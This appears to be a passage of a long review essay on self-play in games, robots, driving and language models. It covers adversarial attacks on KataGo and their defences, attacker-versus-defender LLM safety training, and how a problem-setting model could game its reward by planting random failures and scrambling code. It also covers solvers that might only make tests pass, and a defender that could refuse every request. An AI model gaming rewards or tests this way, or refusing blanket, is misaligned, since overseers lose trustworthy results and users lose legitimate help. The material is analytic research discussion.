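| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
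| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Apple gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | None |

These figures add up both players' points, so they aren't win rates. Agents that hadn't trained together tagged each other less often than agents that had, either because they attacked less well or because they escaped more easily. Either way, the policies had adapted to one particular opponent, even though every run used the same rules and algorithm. Scores barely fell in the other two games, presumably because the agents there had little need to respond to each other.

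The last column comes from a version of policy-space response oracles that trains several levels of policies in parallel, each against a mixture of policies. On the largest map, three levels cut the loss to 24.6%, five to 15.6% and ten to 15.0%, so most of the benefit came from the first five levels. These results are for the whole mixture. When only the top-level policy played, the loss was 14.7% on the smallest map and 11.8% on the largest, so a single network also gave much of the benefit.

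Lanctot and colleagues also tested their methods in Leduc poker against fixed programs that had taken no part in training. Their methods won more from these programs than neural fictitious self-play did, but neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable, meaning it would lose less to the opponent best able to beat it. The policy with the better average result also had the worse worst case in repeated rock-paper-scissors.

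### Programs that fight over memory

Core War is a 1984 programming game in which short programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory. The computer runs one instruction from each warrior in turn, and a warrior wins by making its opponents crash while it survives. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved warriors by having a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and alter them. Their search kept a varied archive of warriors because keeping only the best one worked less well.

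The first experiment used a separate search to evolve warriors against each of 294 human-written warriors. On average, a warrior that the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7% of the 294, while an evolved warrior beat or tied 27.9%. Of the human warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. This last figure is weak evidence that individual warriors do well against many opponents, because the collection includes a specialist trained against each of the 294.

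In the second experiment, the opponents changed during training. Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs, each from a different human-written warrior. In every round, they evolved a new warrior to do well in a battle against earlier champions from the same run. The number of past champions it faced, called the history length, ranged from one (only the latest) to ten. They then tested the warriors one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors that the runs hadn't used as training opponents, and defined generality as the share that a warrior beat or tied.

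Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length. Even at a length of one, where each warrior had to beat only its immediate predecessor, later warriors tended to do better against opponents they had not met. One of the best warriors beat 80% of the human programs. But the changing opponents may not explain all of the improvement. Each round's search started from all the earlier champions, so later warriors also came from more total search. To separate the two effects, we would have to compare these runs with equally long searches against a single fixed opponent.

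Agents cycled less with a history of ten than with a history of one. Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer sets of three warriors in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. Cycling and growing generality can therefore occur together. The disc game described earlier has only cycling, because every agent has the same average result.

Although the runs started from different warriors, the warriors they produced also became more alike in how they scored against each human program. The trend was weak and appeared only when the researchers pooled many runs. Their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The code didn't converge, at least as measured by a text-embedding model, which turns each program into a list of numbers. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated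 species evolve similar traits by different genetic routes. However, two warriors with similar results may still use different tactics.

### Predators, prey and opponents from other runs

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared four ways of choosing opponents for simulated wheeled robots. Predators had to touch the prey as quickly as possible, and prey had to avoid capture. A predator scored close to 1 for a quick capture, and the prey scored 1 minus the predator's score. Each method had ten runs of 75 billion simulation steps.

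Three of the methods draw opponents at random from an archive of past champions. The Archive method keeps every champion. Maxsolve*, a variant of MaxSolve, keeps at most 25,000 and deletes any champion that another in the archive matches or outperforms against opponents from every period. Archive* combines champions from ten populations in one archive, which makes its contents more varied.

Simione and Nolfi's *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) introduced the Generalist method, which keeps no archive. The method uses some opponents for training and others for validation, much as machine learning splits data. In the 2025 version, each side has 80 robots. Copies of ten robots from one side evolve against ten strong opponents for 20 generations and then face all 80 opponents. A copy enters the population only if it outperforms one of the worst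 members in this wider test. This discards robots that improved against their ten training opponents but got worse against the others.

For the final comparison, Nolfi and Pagliuca took the best predator and the best prey from each of the 40 runs and had every predator chase every prey:

| Method | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.34 | 0.55 |
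| Archive* | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Nearly all of these opponents came from other runs, so the robots had never met them or their ancestors. The Generalist robots were significantly better than the rest in both roles. Archive* also significantly beat the plain Archive method, which suggests that opponents from ten separate lineages added useful variety that past opponents from a single lineage lacked.

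The paper's abstract states that all four methods lead to global progress in the long term, but also that only the Generalist method produces global progress during evolution. The results section shows how both can be true. Under every method, later robots mostly did better than earlier ones against opponents from both the past and the future of their own run. Under the Generalist method, each phase improved on the last, but under the other three, robots got worse during some periods.

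The evidence for steady progress is weaker than the evidence for the final ranking. It comes from matches against opponents in the same run, and the plotted results average ten runs, so setbacks in individual runs could cancel out. The matches between runs included only champions from the last 40 generations, so they show which method produced the best robots but not whether those robots' ancestors had improved steadily against opponents from other runs.

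### When older opponents don't help

Big 2 is a card game in which four players race to empty their hands. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained policies against their current selves, against a pool of saved checkpoints, or only against a rule-based player called Smart. Each policy then played 1,000 games against each of three kinds of rule-based opponent. An average player would win 25% of the time. These are the results for policies trained with PPO:

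| Training opponents | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Checkpoint pool | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training only against Smart gave the worst results, even in games against Smart. Patwa suggests that a predictable opponent steers games into the same few situations, so the learner explores less. A learner playing its current self always faces an opponent about as strong as it is, which punishes the mistakes the learner still makes. Playing old checkpoints uses up practice on mistakes the learner has already dealt with.

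Training against the current self had a small advantage over training against the checkpoint pool. Against Smart, the difference was 2.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points at 1,000 games per result. Each result also comes from a single training run. With a second algorithm, Monte Carlo Q, training against the current self again did best, but training against the checkpoint pool did worst, about 4 to 6 points behind.

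I suspect that part of self-play's advantage comes from having more data. Every method trained on the same number of games, but in self-play the current policy played all four seats and learned from the decisions made in each, while in Smart-only training it played and learned from only one.

*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) reports a different result from a badminton simulation. Ding first trained policies mainly against recent checkpoints, and their ratings stopped rising after about 3 million steps. When training then switched to a broader selection of past opponents, the ratings kept rising until about 5 or 6 million steps. This comparison used five independent seeds, so it is less likely than Patwa's to reflect one lucky run.

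The two results are compatible if training against the current self brings the fastest progress at first and variety matters once progress slows. Patwa also expects that a checkpoint pool might help in longer training. But Ding's test opponents were checkpoints from the same project, so the higher ratings could reflect better play against the learner's own past versions rather than against outside opponents.

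### Driving among strangers

Researchers also use self-play to train driving policies, which will eventually share the road with people. Driving isn't zero-sum, so a policy that fails with unfamiliar drivers doesn't necessarily lack skill or have a different goal. Keeping left is safe if everyone does it, and so is keeping right, but two skilled drivers who both want to arrive safely can still crash if they learned different conventions.

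Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained policies with a reward only for reaching a destination without a collision or leaving the road. They tested them among copies of themselves and then among vehicles that replayed recorded human trajectories. Replayed vehicles don't react, so the researchers separately counted collisions that the policy caused. They also trained policies with a penalty for departing from a network that had learned to imitate 30 minutes of human driving:

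| Result | Self-play only | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions among copies | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Collisions in human traffic | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| At-fault collisions in human traffic | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Leaving the road in human traffic | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Overall success in human traffic | 96.7% | 96.8% |

Self-play alone produced drivers that usually coped with human traffic. Adding human data made the policy much better at avoiding human-driven cars, but the policy also left the road more often, so its overall success hardly changed. The faults of the policy trained only by self-play included driving through narrow gaps where the policy with human data waited.

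*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) shows dependence on familiar partners more clearly. In 63 test scenarios, two copies of the policy approached a junction on a collision course. They never crashed, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, the reverse of the usual rule. Among rule-based vehicles in another simulator, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake, met an oncoming car and stopped, and neither vehicle then made way for the other. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. Gigaflow, an earlier and much larger self-play system, never got blocked on the same routes, so self-play doesn't always produce this weakness.

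Training against more varied drivers can help here too. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave half the cars in training an extra reward for increasing the uncertainty in neighbouring cars' networks about what to do. On the nuPlan dataset, which they hadn't used in training, the resulting policy reached its destination in 99.24% of tests, compared with 98.27% for ordinary self-play. The collision rates were nearly equal, at 9.53% and 9.61%. The test changed the roads as well as the other drivers, so we can't attribute the whole gain to better handling of unfamiliar drivers.

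*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) comes closest to repeating the laser-tag test. It pairs driving policies trained from different random seeds and reports that its method's gains don't depend on familiar partners. Variety can also come from sources other than self-play. In *DriveZero* (2026), policies trained by self-play had no consistent advantage over one trained as a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic, despite receiving twice as many updates.

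### One habit or one goal

These experiments suggest that a policy learns to play well against a wider range of opponents when its training opponents differ in ways that affect play, and that adding more past opponents is a less reliable method. The Generalist robots, which had 80 current opponents and no archive, did better than robots that could meet thousands of old champions.

How far we can generalize from wins against many opponents depends on how those opponents were chosen. If a warrior beat all 317 human programs, and they were a random sample of the programs people write, we could be 95% confident that it would lose to fewer than 1% of such programs. But we would learn almost nothing about how it would do against a program written specifically to beat it.

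Even a perfect record would not show that the warrior had the goal of winning. In Core War, programs that launch many threads tend to do best, because an opponent has to stop every thread to win. A warrior could therefore beat most unfamiliar opponents by following the same routine whatever they did. We would need to see what it does against an opponent that makes the routine fail. If it switched to another method that worked, the goal of winning would explain both methods, and a fixed routine would not.

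Ding ran a test closer to this by setting up moments in a badminton rally and recording which shots the policy favoured. It favoured fast, deep shots when the opponent was out of position, and gave more probability to softer, shorter ones when the opponent was already waiting at the back of the court. The player also hit the shuttle from a different place in each situation, so the opponent's position may not account for the whole difference. Both choices fit a policy that aims to win the rally, so this is still better evidence for a goal than a win rate. But a policy that had only learned separate responses to familiar positions would make the same choices, and both positions were of a kind the policy would have met in training.

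One of Nolfi and Pagliuca's Generalist predators was effective against most prey, including prey from other runs. But when one prey champion moved back and forth, the predator spun in place and posed no threat to it. The spinning looks more like a response triggered by the prey's movement than a poor attempt at capture. A predator with the goal of catching prey might still fail if it misjudged where the prey was going, but spinning in place does not bring it any closer.

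## What do the defeats of superhuman Go programs show about their goal?

The predator that spun in place may have lacked either a skill or a goal, and the same doubt arises about much stronger agents. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is far better than any human in ordinary play, but it loses to opponents that human amateurs can beat. Detailed studies of these losses give some evidence about whether KataGo lacks a skill or a goal.

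In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it.

### What KataGo maximizes

As Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains, KataGo starts from random play and learns only from games against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs probabilities for the next move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations. Each visit adds one position to the search tree, which the program reaches by repeatedly following the move $c$ with the highest value of

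$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}.$$

$V(c)$ is the average utility found so far after that move, $P(c)$ is the probability the network assigns to it, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has visited it. The search therefore favours moves with a high average utility, but it also tries plausible moves it has rarely visited.

The network learns to predict the result of each self-play game and to give more probability to the moves that the search visited most, so training doesn't directly reward it for winning. Winning affects training indirectly, through the search that chooses the moves in those games and through a test for new networks. A new network replaces the current one only if it wins at least 100 of 200 games between them.

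The search doesn't maximize the probability of winning alone, either. Wu added a reward for the margin of victory, to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing handicap games. If $x$ is the final margin, negative for a loss, the utility is

$$u(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x) + 0.4 \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right),$$

where $b$ is the width of the board and $x_0$ is the margin that the network predicted when the search began. (The weight was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run.) Every win is worth more than 0.6 and every loss less than −0.6, so a certain win always beats a certain loss. When the result is uncertain, however, KataGo can trade safety for points. On a full-size board, finishing 10 points better than expected adds 0.12, as much as a rise of 6 percentage points in the probability of winning.

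### An attacker that loses to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries started from random play and faced progressively stronger versions of KataGo. During search, they used KataGo's own network to predict its replies.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while a few of the adversary's stones still kept one of KataGo's areas from counting. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

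A second adversary, trained with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, exploited a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at that setting.

This result sets a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. It also completes a cycle in which amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. The samples described earlier, which suggested that strong play has few cycles, contained no player like this adversary.

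Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the adversary's game records. Without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it nine free stones. Other people have since used the attack to beat several leading programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. The attack therefore doesn't depend on a memorized sequence of moves or on a quirk of one network.

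### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of removing the weakness. KataGo's developer had already begun the first in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made positions containing such rings. That share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further, using 8% as much computation as the defence had used, its win rate rose to 92%.

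They also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

For the second defence, they ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results against that adversary levelled off. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits per move, the final KataGo beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds in most games. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the final KataGo, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits per move.

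The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which information mostly spreads from each point to its neighbours, layer by layer. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails for larger groups. For example, if the network counts the empty points around a group by adding them up from stone to stone, it might count the same points twice when the group forms a ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly professional strength through self-play but had the same weakness.

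| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
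| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely remaining cause. A program whose opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way may explore little, so it may settle on a method of judging groups that fails on rings. They are tentative, and also mention that the problem might lie in deep learning more generally.

I think the second defence is some evidence against blaming self-play alone. Almost a fifth of the program's games in each round were against an opponent that attacked its rings, yet it was still vulnerable to new versions of the attack. A better test would be to train an equally strong program against a varied population of opponents. Tseng and colleagues recommend methods such as policy-space response oracles for this.

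The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat. The 2026 release notes for KataGo 1.16.5 list experimental support for training transformers, but the third defence gives little reason to expect that this change alone will remove the weakness.

### Does KataGo misjudge the position?

KataGo may aim to win but fail to detect that a ring of its stones is in danger. Its predictions support this explanation. Wang and colleagues found that in a typical defeat, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

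If that estimate had been right, leaving the ring undefended would have been reasonable. Suppose KataGo estimates a 1% risk of losing the ring and with it the game. By its utility function, removing that risk is worth at most 0.024, whereas finishing five points further ahead is worth 0.066. Taking the points is therefore the choice consistent with its utility function, and the mistake is in the 1% estimate. The reward for points can't be the underlying cause of the weakness, because Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo have it too and are rewarded only for winning.

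Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations (the numbers that its layers compute) for two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed a ring or broke it. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. A version of KataGo retrained on ring positions differed from the original in a similar pattern at the same layer. These results suggest that the channels help determine how the network evaluates rings and that retraining changed that evaluation, but don't establish what the channels represent.

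If a program's goal is to win but it misjudges some positions, more search should help, because the program may then find the capture in time. If its search were instead aimed at something that merely tends to accompany winning, as reaching the right-hand wall did in CoinRun, there would be no particular reason for more search to save the game. The adversary's win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them may be chance, but the overall decline is clear. The new adversary's win rate against the nine-round program fell much faster, from 81% to 4%, when the visits increased from 512 to 4,096.

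Ten million visits don't solve the problem completely, partly because the network guides the search. In Wu's 2019 settings, an untried move starts with an estimated utility up to 0.2 below that of the current position. If the network gives the move that saves the ring a probability of only 0.1%, and the usual moves all look fine, the search won't try it until about 33,000 visits. Even then, the network's evaluations of the positions that follow may be wrong.

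### Playing on in decided games

AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo resigned hopeless games during training, but KataGo plays them to the end. Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns, KataGo searches less and keeps fewer positions for training. At a 1% chance, it keeps 28% of them. Careless moves in such positions could therefore result from limited training on them.

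A match in July 2026 gives some evidence about how KataGo plays when it is behind. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Before the match he said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. The press reports describe territorial play and a conventional fight in the centre, and none mentions a ring attack.

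KataGo didn't play carelessly when it was behind. In the first game, Shin's estimated chance of winning had passed 99% before he made a mistake in one corner and lost. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes nearly five hours of pressure in the second game, which Shin won by only 4.5 points. These games count against the idea that KataGo falls back on habitual moves once it is losing. They are weaker evidence that it was pursuing a win, because it also gets utility from losing by a smaller margin.

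Shin also noticed something missing from KataGo's play. "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks," he said in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). A person who cared only about winning might set a trap that would probably fail, since losing by 30 points is no worse than losing by three. KataGo's utility function gives it a reason not to do this. Suppose a trap would raise its chance of winning from 1% to 3% but leave it about five points worse off on average. The better chance is worth 0.04 and the lost points cost about 0.066, so KataGo should decline. (These figures use the weight from Wu's 2019 run, and the settings in the match may have been different.)

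KataGo may also underestimate how often traps work. Its search uses its own network to choose both sides' moves, so it evaluates a trap as if Shin would reply the way KataGo would.

### Opponents unlike KataGo

That assumption suggests another reading, on which KataGo tries to win only against opponents like itself. Little evidence supports this as a claim about its goal. KataGo beats amateurs, professionals and other programs, whose styles differ from its own in many ways. Its network also receives very little information about its opponent. The inputs describe the stones, the rules, the last five moves and some tactical features of the position, but not who is playing.

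The first defence also suggests that KataGo misjudged the positions themselves. In the extra training games, KataGo played both sides, starting from positions with rings on the board, and this made it much better at beating the original adversary. If its estimates had been wrong only for games against other opponents, these games would have given it nothing to correct.

This reading is more plausible as a claim about competence. Self-play exposes KataGo mainly to positions that it tends to create, although Wu varied the rules and openings and included some handicap games. In ordinary self-play, neither side knows how to exploit a ring, so neither learns to defend one. Starting fewer than one in a thousand self-play games with a ring was enough for KataGo to defeat the original adversary, which suggests that such positions had been very rare.

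### Heuristics in the network, a goal in the search

The slow progress of the defences supports the remaining reading, that the programs follow a mix of heuristics that usually coincide with winning. The ring attacks differ in the size and location of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it, but Tseng and colleagues note that they look much alike to people, who find them about equally easy to defend against. The networks learned to handle one version after another without becoming safe against the next. They seem to have learned a collection of partial rules rather than a general understanding of when a ring is in danger.

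But an agent can rely on heuristics to judge who is winning and still have winning as its goal. A chess beginner may judge positions by counting pieces and still be trying to checkmate the opponent. KataGo's defeats would count against such a goal if it kept making moves that it had enough information to recognize as useless. The gift attack comes closest to showing this, because giving up the two stones wouldn't benefit KataGo even without the rule against repetition, and the network receives an input that marks moves this rule forbids. However, the attack becomes much less effective when KataGo searches more, which suggests that the mistake comes from the network and that the search can override it.

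The evidence best supports the view that the complete KataGo program pursues winning, with some weight on the score margin, and misjudges certain positions. A mix of heuristics remains a plausible account of how the network judges those positions. The evidence counts against the idea that KataGo's goal extends only to opponents like itself, though its training does limit the positions it plays well.

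This is less informative about self-play than it may seem, because Wu wrote the goal into the search. If he reversed the sign of the utility function and left the network unchanged, the search would favor moves likely to lose. Self-play supplied the estimates and the suggested moves, but it didn't have to produce a goal.

Without search, the network plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players, and it lost all 1,048 of its games against the ring adversary. Reversing the utility function wouldn't change the moves it suggests unless someone retrained it. Its wins and losses don't show whether it learned only to imitate moves that the search found or does some looking ahead of its own, as researchers have reported for a chess network.

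## What do language models trained by self-play become good at?

KataGo's designer wrote its utility function into the search. Language models trained by self-play usually act without such a search, so any goal of winning has to come from the network itself. Researchers apply the name "self-play" to three different arrangements:

| Arrangement | What training rewards | What the changing party supplies |
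|---|---|---|
| Two copies play a zero-sum game | 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | Opposition |
| One role sets problems and another solves them | Solver: a correct answer. Setter: problems that the solver sometimes fails | Tasks |
| A model learns to prefer reference answers to its own earlier ones | Raising the probability of the reference answer by a larger factor than that of the earlier answer | Examples to move away from |

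Only the first is self-play in the sense used for Go and poker. In the second, the solver is rewarded for correct answers, regardless of the setter's reward. In the third, the earlier copy writes all its answers before the update begins.

### Playing games against a copy

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one language model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. The reward $R$ came only at the end of a game. Because one seat may have an advantage, the training program kept a running average $b$ of the reward for each seat and scored each result as $R - b$. If the first player averages 0.2, a win from that seat counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2.

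Without this correction, the model's written reasoning before its moves soon shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, the average rose from 40% to 47%. The reward for winning was the same in both cases, so the reward alone didn't make the model reason.

Liu and colleagues then tested several models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which they had used in training. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model:

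| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The first three are base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the last two, which had already had further training, gained 2.0 and 1.4. Part of the base models' gain may therefore come from learning to work through a problem and state an answer, which the last two already did. The choice of games seems to matter little, since training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4%.

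The results depended on the opponent. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. Training against either of two fixed language models improved the learner's benchmark scores, but they levelled off below those from self-play. Liu and colleagues also cite win rates as evidence of continued learning. The learner trained against a fixed Gemini model went from winning 0% of games against it to 62.5%, while the self-play learner stayed between 50% and 53% against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. But a steady win rate against a recent copy doesn't show overall progress, so the benchmark scores are better evidence.

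In three games that it hadn't trained on, the model trained on all three original games did much better than the base model against another version of Gemini:

| Player | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |
| Model trained on three games | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |

An ordinary instruction-tuned model came within about 6 points of the self-play model on average, so most of the improvement is of a kind that other training also provides. Pig Dice depends heavily on luck, and a jump in win rate from 0.2% to nearly 100% probably reflects learning to make legal moves more than learning strategy. The results also depended on the opponent. A model trained only on negotiation beat Gemini in 98.6% of Pig Dice games but won only 1.1% against models trained on the other two games.

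Liu and colleagues suggest that the model carries habits of reasoning from games to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model considered cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions, and calculated expected values in 78% of games and 28% of solutions. These figures fit the suggestion, but they don't show that the habits caused the higher scores.

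The results support the view that self-play improves problem-solving more widely, though the models also learned some of the format. They are weak evidence that the model wants to win, because a mathematics problem has no opponent to beat. Researchers could test this unusually directly in a language model, because the prompt states the rules. They could tell the trained model that three in a row now loses at tic-tac-toe and see whether it avoids completing a line. The model from before self-play would need the same test, because it may already be able to follow such an instruction. None of the experiments above changed a rule in this way.

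### Attackers and defenders

Safety training can use a similar game. An attacker model writes requests meant to draw out harmful answers, and a defender model has to answer them safely. A judge, often a third model, decides which model succeeded. If the reward is zero-sum, the defender's tasks come from its opponent. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 project that uses online self-play to make language models safer.

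A defender could win every round of this game by refusing every request, so its training also needs harmless requests and a reward for answering them. Even then, a defender that beats attackers from the same loop may have learned to recognize harmful requests or only the attacker's style. Testing it on attacks written by people and on harmless requests in the attacker's style would help show which. A newly trained adversary still beat the final version of KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence, which is a reason for caution. The experiments described here don't show what goal, if any, a defender acquires.

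### Setting problems for a copy

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model both to set and to solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the others. A computer runs the program to check the answer, so nobody has to write the problems. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If a share $s$ of its attempts succeed, the setter earns

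$$r_{\text{set}} = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1.\end{cases}$$

The zero rewards discourage the setter from causing disengagement by proposing tasks so hard or so easy that the solver learns nothing from them. Both roles also receive penalties for badly formatted output.

Training on these puzzles raised the average mathematics scores of two models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Models trained on code problems chosen by experts gained only 0.65 points in mathematics. The benchmarks didn't use the kind of puzzle the setter wrote, so the solver had learned more than the format of those puzzles. As in *SPIRAL*, though, part of the gain may have come from a base model learning to reason at length.

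*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to real software. The setter damages a working codebase and weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. The solver gets the missing tests and must repair the code. Its reward is 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The setter's reward is −1 for an invalid bug, −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never fixes, and $1 - 1.8s$ for a valid bug that the solver sometimes fixes, where $s$ is the fraction of attempts that succeed.

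This seems to favour bugs that the solver almost never fixes. But the training program estimates $s$ from only eight attempts, and all eight will usually fail on a bug with a true solve rate of 1%. If the true rate is $p$, the setter's expected reward for a valid bug is

$$1 - 1.8\,\big[\,p + (1-p)^8\,\big],$$

where $(1-p)^8$ is the probability that all eight attempts fail.

| True solve rate | Setter's expected reward |
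|---|---|
| 1% | −0.68 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 26% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.09 |
| 80% | −0.44 |

The setter's expected reward is highest when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time, though Wei and colleagues give the figure as around 20%. Zhao and colleagues' reward has the same optimum if the solver gets eight attempts, because its expected value is $1 - [p + (1-p)^8]$, where $p$ is the solver's chance of success on each attempt.

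### What a very capable setter would do

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable setter could hold the solve rate at this optimum without teaching the solver anything useful. It could plant code that makes the program fail at random 74% of the time, then scramble the codebase so that the solver can't find the planted code. The solver would succeed 26% of the time whatever it tried. If the rules required repeatable results, the setter could make success depend on a number calculated from the text of the solver's code. Rerunning an attempt would then always give the same result, but different attempts would still pass or fail as if at random.

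A setter with fewer options could do something similar by adjusting the difficulty of one narrow kind of task. For example, it could chain together small problems and require the solver to get them all right. If the solver gets each problem right 90% of the time, it solves a chain of 13 about 25% of the time. If it improves to 95% on each problem, the setter can restore roughly the same solve rate by doubling the chain to 26. The solver has to keep improving at this one task, and learning stops when it can't.

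Wei and colleagues expect extensive self-play to lead to superhuman play in Go and chess. They contrast those games with their bug-setting game, where the solver stops improving if the setter plays very well. They therefore recommend grounding the setter in large amounts of varied real code and keeping it from drifting far from its original instructions.

Their solver did keep improving over 150 training steps, gaining 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. It stayed ahead of a version trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests. The benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, so the improvement carried over to a format the solver hadn't seen in self-play training.

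However, the setter may not have been much of an opponent. When Wei and colleagues rewarded it only for producing valid bugs and ignored the solve rate, the solver did almost as well. They suggest that the solve rate is too noisy to teach the setter which bugs are hard. Training only on stored bugs from earlier runs did worse, so new tasks seem to have mattered more than rewarding the setter for stumping the solver. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, also report that for mathematical planning problems, rewarding the setter for problems with many interdependent constraints worked better than rewarding it according to the solve rate.

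These results don't show whether the solver aims to repair software or only to make tests pass. Wei and colleagues restored the original test files before scoring and removed the code's history, so the solver couldn't succeed by editing tests or looking up the old version. These precautions are sensible for training, but they remove the situations that would distinguish the two goals.

### What keeps the loop from collapsing

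Problem-setting loops often fail well before the setter becomes that capable. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reward or the tasks that enter training cause these failures. Their solver predicted the output of Python programs. A filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, any readable proposal could enter training.

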